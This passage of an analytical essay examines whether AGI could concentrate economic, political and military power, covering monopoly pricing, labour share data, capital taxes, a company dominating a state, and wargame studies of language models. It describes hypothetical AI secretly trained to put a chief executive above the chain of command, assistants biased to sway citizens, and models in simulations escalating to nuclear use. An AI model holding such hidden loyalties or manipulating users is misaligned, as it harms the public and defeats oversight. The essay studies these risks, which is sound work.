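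Albrecht's reply is a good answer to the prediction that the heirs of today's rich will end up owning nearly everything, but a much weaker one to the claim that inequality would grow. If capital's share of national income rose from a third to 79% and ownership stayed as it is, most people would receive a much smaller part of that income than they do now.

### What a monopoly would add

Suppose an AI task costs 20 cents to run, and customers would buy 80 tasks at 20 cents each, 40 at 60 cents and none at a dollar. Competition would push the price down to 20 cents. A company with no competitors would make the most profit by charging 60 cents, earning 40 cents on each of 40 tasks, or $16. Its customers would be $24 worse off than under competition. The company would gain $16 of that, and nobody would get the other $8, which is what customers would have gained from the 40 tasks they no longer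 buy.

More generally, a monopolist's best price satisfies

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1/ε,

where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price goes up by 1%. If customers have good alternatives, ε is large and the company has to price close to cost. If they can't do without the product, ε is small and the markup is large. AGI might be harder to do without than anything a company has sold before, especially for a business whose rivals already use it.

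AI developers need some power over prices to make money. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) explain in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of copying it, which is almost nothing. So whoever pays to produce information can earn the money back only by limiting who gets it, through patents, secrecy or monopoly. A trained model is also information, so companies with equally good models might compete their profits away, while a company that kept a better model to itself might charge nearly whatever it liked.

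The available evidence is closer to the first of these pictures. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reports Korinek and McKelvey's estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Output per dollar of compute therefore rose almost ninefold each year.

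But falling prices don't rule out a monopoly. If ε is 1.5 at every price, a monopolist charges three times its cost, so when its cost falls 13-fold, its price does too. Customers benefit greatly but still pay three times what they would under competition. The estimate also tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, such as last year's best. A monopolist would have the most power over the price of this year's best, because a trader or lawyer whose opponent has the newest model can't make do with an old one. And Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices artificially low for now to grow quickly.

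The largest visible profits in 2026 went to the chipmaker Nvidia. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, or 56 cents of every dollar it took in, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Much of that money came from cloud companies and AI developers, which have to earn it back from customers who can switch easily. Cloud companies have other profitable businesses to support them in the meantime. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of a new technology have usually received less of the profit than the owners of whatever people need in order to use it. Railways, for example, mainly benefited people who had goods to transport.

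Growiec and colleagues go further, with a model in which AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, and the income goes to owners of the scarce hardware that runs it. They assume that prices roughly follow what each input contributes, which leaves little room for monopoly. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, makes nearly the opposite assumption. His simulated AI owner collects a fee worth about an eighth of the economy's output, and in some versions a quarter or almost half, as the owner gains pricing power and AI takes over entire jobs. These fractions are assumptions, not forecasts, but the gap between almost nothing and almost half shows how much the AI owner's share of income depends on whether AGI has one seller.

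Monopoly also affects wages. Autor and Kausik's finding that a falling labour share can raise pay holds only under competition, where the machines that reduce labour's share also make workers more productive. If the share falls because companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. So the two developments Adams warns about could affect an ordinary worker in opposite ways. Automation under competition might raise her pay even as her share of a much bigger economy shrinks, but monopoly would take away some of that gain.

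### What pay and jobs show so far

Workers' share of income in the United States was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In 1960 it was 66.2%, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. In the year to mid-2026, output per hour rose by 2.2% while real hourly pay fell by 0.1%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8%.

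These figures cover businesses outside farming. Across the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of income in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share at the same time.

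Most of the decline in labor's share of national income came too early for AI to have caused it. In a speech quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Even recent productivity gains come mainly from ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026) in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. But Daco thinks AI is concentrating the gains in fewer firms. He compares this to the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when a few companies gained first and wages rose later as cheap software spread.

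The economist Joel Prakken doubts that the labour share has fallen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he points out that the official measure includes import duties and similar taxes in total income, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Duties have risen sharply, which makes the workers' share look smaller. When Prakken leaves these taxes out, he finds no decline up to the first quarter of 2026. He regards a falling labour share as the clearest sign that AI agents are replacing workers, so he concludes that this hasn't yet happened on a scale that affects the whole economy.

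By contrast, economists writing in ProMarket compared industries using records that covered more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They found that output, employment and wages all grew strongly in the sectors most exposed to generative AI, but workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. At that rate, workers become better off while their share of income falls. If they start with 55% of income, and income then grows by 10% with 29% of the gain going to them, their share falls to just under 53%. Workers got the least in states where it was hard for them to change employer or occupation, which suggests that bargaining power matters as well as technology.

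However, the effects began well before ChatGPT. Older kinds of AI may have caused them, but the exposed sectors may also have been growing for other reasons.

The signs are worse for young people looking for their first professional job. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) finds growing pressure on entry-level jobs, because AI can do many of the tasks employers used to give new graduates. Its evidence comes from experiments, freelance markets and surveys of young people, which are a weak basis for conclusions about total employment. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) describes scarce job openings and slower wage growth across the economy, but also a shift of income from labour to capital that goes back to the 1980s.

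We can't tell from any of this what σ will be once AI can do nearly all intellectual work. The labour share could hold steady for years and then drop quickly when the last tasks that need people disappear. Automation and monopoly both lower the national labour share, so economists can't tell from the share alone which one caused a fall. To separate them, they would need to know how far AI companies' prices exceed their costs, and the companies keep most of that information private.

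### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a steep, progressive and preferably worldwide tax on capital is almost the only way to limit inequality. They expect such a tax to be easier in some ways than it is today, because if people no longer earn their incomes by working hard, a government needn't worry that taxing them will discourage hard work.

Trammell and Patel agree that capital will leave countries that tax it more, and they think the problem will get worse. A factory that needs no workers can go anywhere, and faster growth speeds up the move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital in about a decade if returns are 5% a year, but in one year if they are 100%. A tax haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish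 it.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay the tax even if every country charged it, because savers who want 4% after tax will save less until the return before tax has risen enough. In the earlier economy with 20% depreciation, a tax of half the net return on capital means machines have to earn 28% instead of 24%, so investors keep fewer of them. With fewer machines, people produce less, and pay falls by about 11%. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, it would make up only about three quarters of what they lost.

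This is a serious argument about the long run, but it assumes that savers insist on exactly 4%. If many rich people would still save at 3%, more of the tax would fall on them. Machines that already exist can't be unbuilt, so at first their owners would pay most of it. And if labour became almost worthless, there would be hardly any wages to reduce. The drawback would then be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel consider worth accepting for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

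A tax on a monopoly's profits, by contrast, doesn't make AI more expensive or reduce how much people use it. The company in the earlier example makes the most money by charging 60 cents. If the government takes half the profit, the company keeps $8 instead of $16, but 60 cents is still its best price. The prospect of such a tax might, however, discourage investment in the next model. If AGI did end up in the hands of one very profitable company, its profits would be an unusually good source of tax revenue, provided that governments could collect it.

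Most governments might not be able to tax the profits from AI. Wossnig distinguishes countries that own AI from countries that import it. The United States can tax the owners because they live there. Britain would see the profits leave as licence fees paid to a foreign company, and its ordinary taxes on companies, robots or computing would not reach most of them. He finds that only a tax at the source works, such as a levy on the AI company's British sales or on the fees as they cross the border. Without one, foreigners gradually buy up the country's capital and end up with about 70% of it in his main simulation. A monopoly could therefore increase inequality between countries even if its home country shared the profits fairly among its citizens.

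Wossnig collects several proposals to tax the use of AI directly. The investor Mark Cuban wants a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure usage. The writer Dave Friedman replies that companies choose how their systems divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by counting differently. He adds that the price of a token has been falling so fast that any fixed charge would soon be either crushing or trivial, and that taxing American providers would favour foreign ones. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on the revenue from models, which would avoid the counting problem but not the foreign competition. Growiec and colleagues think taxes on AI software will eventually raise very little, because they expect the money to be in hardware.

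They also consider taxes on consumption. A constant tax on spending doesn't penalise saving, so it avoids much of Albrecht's objection. But poorer people spend more of what they earn, and a rich family that spends little can keep accumulating capital. Land is even harder to move abroad than spending, but taxes on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of income.

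Governments also have to decide how to distribute the money, whatever its source. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would soon become insignificant in a fast-growing economy. They would tie the payment to capital income, but expect capital owners to lobby for one that grows more slowly.

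### Sharing ownership instead

A government could give people capital rather than income. Under universal basic capital, every citizen would hold a stake in a fund that owned part of the AI companies or of the whole economy. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to the other remedies because payments rise automatically with profits and because it changes who owns the machines as well as who receives the money. Citizens must not be able to sell their stakes, or poor people would sell to rich ones and the old distribution would soon return.

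Norway already does something similar with its oil revenue. Autor and Kausik contrast Norway with the many mineral-rich countries where a monarch or a few oligarchs take most of the proceeds. But Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, so its example mainly shows that a fund can work where people already trust the government.

The hard part is getting the shares. A government that buys them at the market price has to find the money, and the price already includes the profits investors expect. Taking them without paying deters other investors. The government could also require companies to issue new shares to the fund, which is in effect a tax on existing shareholders. Whoever votes the fund's shares would have a say in how the companies use AGI, so a remedy for private concentration could add to the government's power.

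Public ownership weakens the link between monopoly and inequality. Trammell and Patel mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few enormous companies, or even one, that would be publicly traded and regulated like an electricity supplier. If everyone had an equal stake in such a company, everyone would share its profits, and the result could be more equal than competition among fifty private firms owned by billionaires. Customers might still pay too much, but they would get some of the money back as shareholders.

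Windfall clauses require less government action. A developer signs a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, such as more than 1% of world output. This promise costs little today because almost nobody expects to have to pay. Even Nvidia's current annual profit is only about 0.2% of world output.

A company that can promise to share future profits at little cost may also find it easy to abandon that promise. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019, with the rest to go to its nonprofit parent, and then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A company could also stay under the profit threshold by reinvesting its profits or by moving them to a subsidiary that never signed. If the money ended up with chipmakers, a clause signed by AI developers wouldn't cover it. The contract also works only while a court can enforce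 it, which might be difficult if the company had become the richest and most capable organisation in the world.

Vincent and colleagues want to give writers, researchers and ordinary users some market power by having them bargain collectively over the data that AI companies train on, as trade unions bargain over pay. This could return some of the income to the people whose work made the models possible, without a new tax. But the largest companies could most easily afford the fees, so expensive data might drive out their smaller competitors. Collective bargaining over data would also do little for bus drivers or cleaners, whose work AGI and robots might replace without using much that they had written.

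## Could a company turn an AGI lead into political power?

The owners of an AI monopoly could be enormously rich and still have to obey the law. To rule other people, they would have to control a government or become too strong for any government to control. Cotra argued in June 2026 that the leading AI company might gain that kind of power after an intelligence explosion, even if its AI had no misaligned goals.

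### How a state could come to depend on one company

Cotra starts by arguing that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is too fast and too frequent for people to follow. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police might need drones too. Eventually every army would rely on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

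This alone doesn't give any company power over a state, since the state can buy its defences from several suppliers, and Cotra accepts that the leading companies are only months apart. But an intelligence explosion could turn those months into a vast gap in capability, and human institutions and every rival AI system might then be useless against the leader's AI. Cotra warns that if Anthropic were the leader, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against Claude.

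From this position, the company could secretly train its AI to put the chief executive's orders above the chain of command, then sell it to the police and the army. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that only the best AI can defend against the best AI. Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems, and they can disconnect a power station from the internet or go back to paper ballots. A model six months out of date might be good enough if the attacker's is only a little better, but nobody knows whether it would be good enough against something vastly more capable. Some defences also have little to do with relative strength. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but the United States cannot simply dictate to it, partly because North Korea has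 nuclear weapons. A company that wanted to overpower a nuclear state would also have to overcome that deterrent.

Weapons are also hard to build in secret. An AI might design a new missile in an afternoon, but the company would still need materials, factories and somewhere to test it. Cyberweapons are an exception, because they need little more than computers, which an AI company already has.

### What political money has bought so far

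A company can influence a government by lobbying, without threatening it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology company.

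Much more money went into the midterm elections in November. Before the vote, AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to the industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Even this is a small amount for the industry, since Nvidia earns that much about every six hours at its latest rate of profit.

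Most of the money went to two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

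The industry did no better in November. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats are a small sample. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become and were avoiding close contests. Some of the candidates the super PACs backed might have lost anyway.

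Political money can also have effects that election results don't show. The AI networks copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation. Other politicians may then drop a bill for fear of being targeted too. The networks had many bills to lobby against, since lawmakers had introduced at least 99 related to AI in the current Congress by October, and about half of those aimed to reduce harms from the technology.

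The industry's money went to both sides, which matters for the argument about AGI. Companies that compete for customers also disagree about regulation, and each can pay to oppose the other. A monopolist would have no such opponent in its industry. It might also have more persuasive tools than advertisements. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company could use AI to study each member of Congress, then offer them money and superhuman help with re-election. How well that would work is unclear, since people may already be fairly good at resisting manipulation.

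### A government that needs the company

Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people are more productive and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, this reason would disappear. 80,000 Hours fears that governments would then mainly serve the companies. Voters could still remove politicians who neglected them, though elections might come too rarely to matter if change was fast.

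However, a government that depends on a company's taxes also has a strong reason to take control of the company rather than obey it. Many countries that depended on oil revenue eventually nationalised the oil companies.

A government might depend even more on the company's advice. Rose Hadshar, the researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, told the organisation in an interview how this could happen. Political parties would use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI would favour people who approved of those companies. Elections would continue, but voters without jobs would choose whichever candidate offered the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar also worries that AI might replace many of the officials who would otherwise object.

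Hadshar doesn't think today's AI could do this. If it never improved, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She fears AI that could do nearly all human work, because it would make turning money into power much easier. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to do the job, and very large organisations are hard to run efficiently. With AGI, the billionaire could run more copies of the AI instead, as long as there was enough compute.

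Ordinary people might also rely on AI to understand politics. A company could train its assistants to favour its interests, or careless training could make them do so by accident. People can check for bias by asking a competitor's model, if that model is good enough to detect it. If one company's AI were far ahead, a weaker model might not be able to tell its biased arguments from sound ones too complex for the weaker model to evaluate.

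The midterms are mildly reassuring. The companies that own the most popular AI assistants have a lot to lose from a public backlash, and the backlash happened anyway. Either they didn't use their assistants to change people's minds about AI, or they tried and failed.

### Growing faster than the rest of the world

A company would have less need to influence governments if it produced more than everyone else put together. Suppose it accounts for 1% of world output and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the world economy grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and is multiplied each year by 2/1.03, or about 1.94. For the company to reach 99% of world output, the ratio has to rise to 99, which is a 9,801-fold increase. This takes

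ln(9,801) ÷ ln(2/1.03) = 9.19 ÷ 0.664 ≈ 14 years.

The result is very sensitive to the company's rate of growth:

| Company's yearly growth | Years to half of world output | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 14 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 20% | 30 | 60 |

No company has yet reached the starting point of revenue equal to 1% of world output, which is about $1.1 trillion of $110 trillion a year. Walmart has the largest revenue, at about 0.6% of world output, and even this exaggerates its size, because most of the money pays for goods that other companies produced. But the world spends around $50 trillion a year on human labour, so a company whose AGI replaced workers could reach $1.1 trillion in revenue by collecting a little over 2% of that sum.

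It would be much harder to keep doubling. After 14 years the company would be producing about 164 times as much as the whole world does now, and several things could stop it long before then:

- **Customers.** After seven years, the entire income of everyone else would only just be enough to buy what the company produced. From then on it would have to be its own main customer, with its machines mostly building more machines.
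- **Energy and land.** The company would need huge numbers of power stations, mines and factories, and permission to build them. Voters who reject data centres may not welcome those either.
- **Regulation.** A government could tax the company heavily or break it up.
- **Imitation.** If everyone else learned to grow just as fast after three years, the company would be stuck at about 7% of world output.

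Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) discusses the question mainly for countries. It concludes that a country would probably need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, since otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The country would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which might be extremely hard. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany.

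A company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could, because one management decides what the company sells, while the US government would have to stop many competing firms from selling abroad. But the company would start much smaller than a country and might have little time before a rival caught up. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on frontier AI, $1 trillion of machines and buildings it has already acquired, and a nine-month lead. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

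Forethought expects that soon after AGI arrives, physical capital will take about a year to double. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. According to a later note in the same essay, success is more plausible than this suggests, because the much better AI available to the company at the end of an intelligence explosion might design machines that multiply faster. Overall, Forethought thinks a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. To do so, it would need a strong monopoly, extraordinary robots and a government that didn't interfere.

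### The fictional Apex AI

None of these routes looks very likely to give a company control of a state by itself, but they could reinforce each other, as an invented story from 80,000 Hours illustrates. In the story, a company called Apex AI supplies the advisers and security systems for a secret government council, and by 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60% of the compute that American AI runs on. The council's economic models, which all run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. AI assistants, most of them made by Apex or Paradox, tell citizens who ask that the merger is good for the country, and the president's proposal fails.

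The story also shows that the company would need other people to overlook a lot. Apex gets its way only because nobody in power checks its advice against an equally good model from an independent company. The government had made such a check much harder by putting all American AI development under one secret council.

### What governments could do about it

Governments have powers that no AI company has, such as arresting executives, freezing bank accounts and sending soldiers into a data centre. A company's ownership of its computers depends on courts stopping other people from taking them. Data centres are also large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, so they are easy to find and switch off.

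Governments can restrict the supply of chips too. US export controls already limit which countries can buy advanced AI chips, so even Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, can't sell to everyone it wants to. The US government could presumably also stop a chipmaker from supplying an AI company that had become too powerful. But export controls also hold back foreign competitors, which could help an American company get the kind of lead Cotra worries about.

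A government would have good reasons to intervene. Forethought thinks national security would be a very strong one if a company was building up a huge industrial base, because the company could use it to make weapons. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than to be overpowered by one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude also suggests that officials don't like depending on a supplier that sets conditions.

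The US government has started to use some of its ordinary legal powers over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating them in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It sent each company 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering, one of the largest in history, to investors that same day. The company said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

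This is fairly strong evidence that a frontier developer still has to answer to the state, since an agency with no special powers over AI could make two of the leading companies hand over internal documents. It is weaker evidence that the state would stop a company from becoming too powerful. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a company could treat its customers honestly while making itself indispensable to the army. The FTC was also still collecting documents and testimony months after the investigation began. That pace is normal, but an AI company might need only a few months to turn a small lead into a large one.

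Anthropic has warned investors that it will probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If the government singles out companies it dislikes, it might also be lenient with companies it likes, possibly including the one with the AGI lead.

### Which premises carry the argument

The size of the lead matters most. If a rival has AI that is nearly as good, as is roughly the case today, the government can change suppliers and use the rival's models to check the leader's advice. Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to make their AI safe. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Both requirements would need outside inspectors.

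Inspectors matter because the argument also relies on secrecy. A government is in the strongest position early on, before it depends on the company and the company has weapons or factories. If the company keeps its best models to itself, officials may not realise they need to act until acting is much harder. But while a company might hide a model or a bias in its advice, it couldn't hide that it produced 7% of the world's output.

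Even a government that saw the danger might fail to act, because it was too slow or because it feared losing tax revenue or falling behind China. Some officials might want to share the company's power. In that case the state's police and army would be on the company's side, so it would not have to overpower the state.

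## Would a military with AGI be quicker to start or escalate a war?

An army already has the weapons to rule by force, which a company would first have to acquire. Janet Adams warned that military development of AGI could be "existential for humanity". That danger is an argument against concentration only if war is more likely or worse when the military alone controls AGI than when civilians control it or several institutions share it.

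A military with AGI might start more wars, escalate the wars it was already fighting, or kill more civilians at the same level of fighting. Evidence for one of these may be only weak evidence for the others. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), for example, the political scientist Richard Betts found that American generals were usually no keener than civilian advisers to enter a war, but wanted to use more force once the country was in one.

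In most countries, political leaders, not generals, decide whether to go to war. President Donald Trump, a civilian, ordered the attack on Iran in 2026. A military monopoly on AGI would therefore make war more or less likely mainly by changing what political leaders believed their military could do and what they expected to lose in a war.

### When cheaper war means more war

A country doesn't necessarily fight more often when fighting costs it less. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why, using a bargaining model in which two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB. On average, A ends up with p − cA and B with 1 − p − cB.

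Suppose they agree instead that A gets a share x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, or x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This range is cA + cB wide, so as long as war costs something, some deal leaves both countries better off than fighting.

If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and each would suffer losses worth 0.20 of the territory in a war, both would accept any share for A between 0.30 and 0.70 instead of fighting. Now suppose AGI lets A fight with robots, and its losses fall to 0.02. A now insists on at least 0.48, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.40 to 0.22. If A has only 0.40 of the territory, it was content before but would now rather fight than accept that share. But B would rather hand over another 0.08 and keep 0.52 than fight a war from which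 it could expect only 0.30. So lower losses let A gain territory by threatening war, but don't by themselves make the two sides fight.

War becomes likely if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at pA and B puts A's chance at pB, they can find a deal only when

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

A disagreement of 0.30 was harmless when the range was 0.40 wide, but it leads to war when the range is 0.22 wide. The same misjudgement is therefore more dangerous when war would do less damage. AGI might also make misjudgements larger, because nobody has seen an army use it in a war.

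Private information can cause a war even if nobody misjudges anything. Suppose B doesn't know whether A's AGI works. A's cost of war is 0.02 if it does and 0.20 if it doesn't. B could offer A 0.48, which A would accept either way. Or B could offer 0.30 and keep 0.70, but then A would go to war if its AGI works. The lower offer is better for B on average if B thinks there is more than a 55% chance that A's AGI doesn't work.

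A could prevent this by proving that its AGI works, but a demonstration might show B how to defend itself. For example, a secret way into B's air defences would become useless soon after B learned about it. Announcing without proof that the AGI works wouldn't help, since A would say the same if it didn't work.

Leaders may also gain from a war that harms their country. If A's leader expects to gain 0.30 personally from a war, for example through re-election, he will demand at least 0.78 instead of 0.48. B will give up at most 0.70 to avoid fighting, so the two can't agree. When A's expected losses from war were 0.20, the same leader would have settled for 0.60. Robots probably make this problem worse in democracies, where voters are likely to mind dead soldiers much more than broken drones.

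Putting civilians in charge of AGI wouldn't remove any of these dangers, though it might reduce the one from secrecy. Foreign governments can find out roughly what a company's models can do if it sells them to the public, whereas an army has reason to hide its best systems. Fearon also describes wars in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later, but this would tempt the rivals of a country with AGI more than the country itself.

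### What slows an army down today

A military needs many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly concluded that war had broken out, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, persuaded him not to launch a nuclear torpedo. An AGI running the submarine would object to such an order only if its developers had trained it to, and a military customer might regard that as a defect. But an AGI might not have made the captain's mistake.

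People also need time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they'd had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

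But faster invention doesn't necessarily mean faster crises. A missile designed in one year instead of ten doesn't cross an ocean any sooner, and two governments that can talk to each other can still agree to wait. Leaders have less time to decide only if waiting is dangerous, for example because the other side's AI could destroy their missiles or cut their communications within minutes. In that case, each side might let machines respond without human approval. As an essay in Just Security points out, software that needs human approval for every action can't act at machine speed, so armies that keep human control give up some of the advantage they wanted from AI.

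Human review of a machine's recommendation may be worth very little, even when there is time for it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate dropped below 30%. The system may well have improved since then, but the figures help show what a human check can do.

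Suppose an army strikes only when Maven and an analyst both identify something as a target. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 6% of cases (Maven's 40% error rate times the analyst's 16%). If the analyst approves whatever Maven proposes, the error rate returns to 40%. The check also fails if both rely on the same faulty information, however careful the analyst is.

Secrecy makes such failures hard to detect. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. If an army doesn't record which strikes involved AI, neither the army nor a parliament or court can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

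### Language models in simulated crises

An army might also escalate on the advice of its AI. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run imaginary countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have behaved no more peacefully.

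In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither player saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The program simulated accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more aggressive one, and it notified only the player whose action it had changed.

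| Model | Games in which it used at least tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller ones meant for the battlefield. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Gemini started its all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

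Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. After a player raised its nuclear alert level or took a stronger nuclear action, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

One reason for these results may be that the models were playing a game with a winner. Giving up territory brought a player closer to losing, and no real people died in a nuclear exchange. A model might have refused to make concessions simply because it was trying to win the game.

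*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking separate questions with no opponent and no score. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. For each scenario, eight American and Chinese models had to recommend what a named country should do from a list of options in random order. The researchers asked every question five times and varied the country and some of the wording, which produced about 380,000 answers.

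In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often (1.9% of its answers), but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

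Payne's models seem much more aggressive than those of Jensen and colleagues partly because Payne's study counts games, while the other counts answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 26% of such games. That is still far below the 64% or more in Payne's study. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games, in which each aggressive move gave the opponent a reason to make another.

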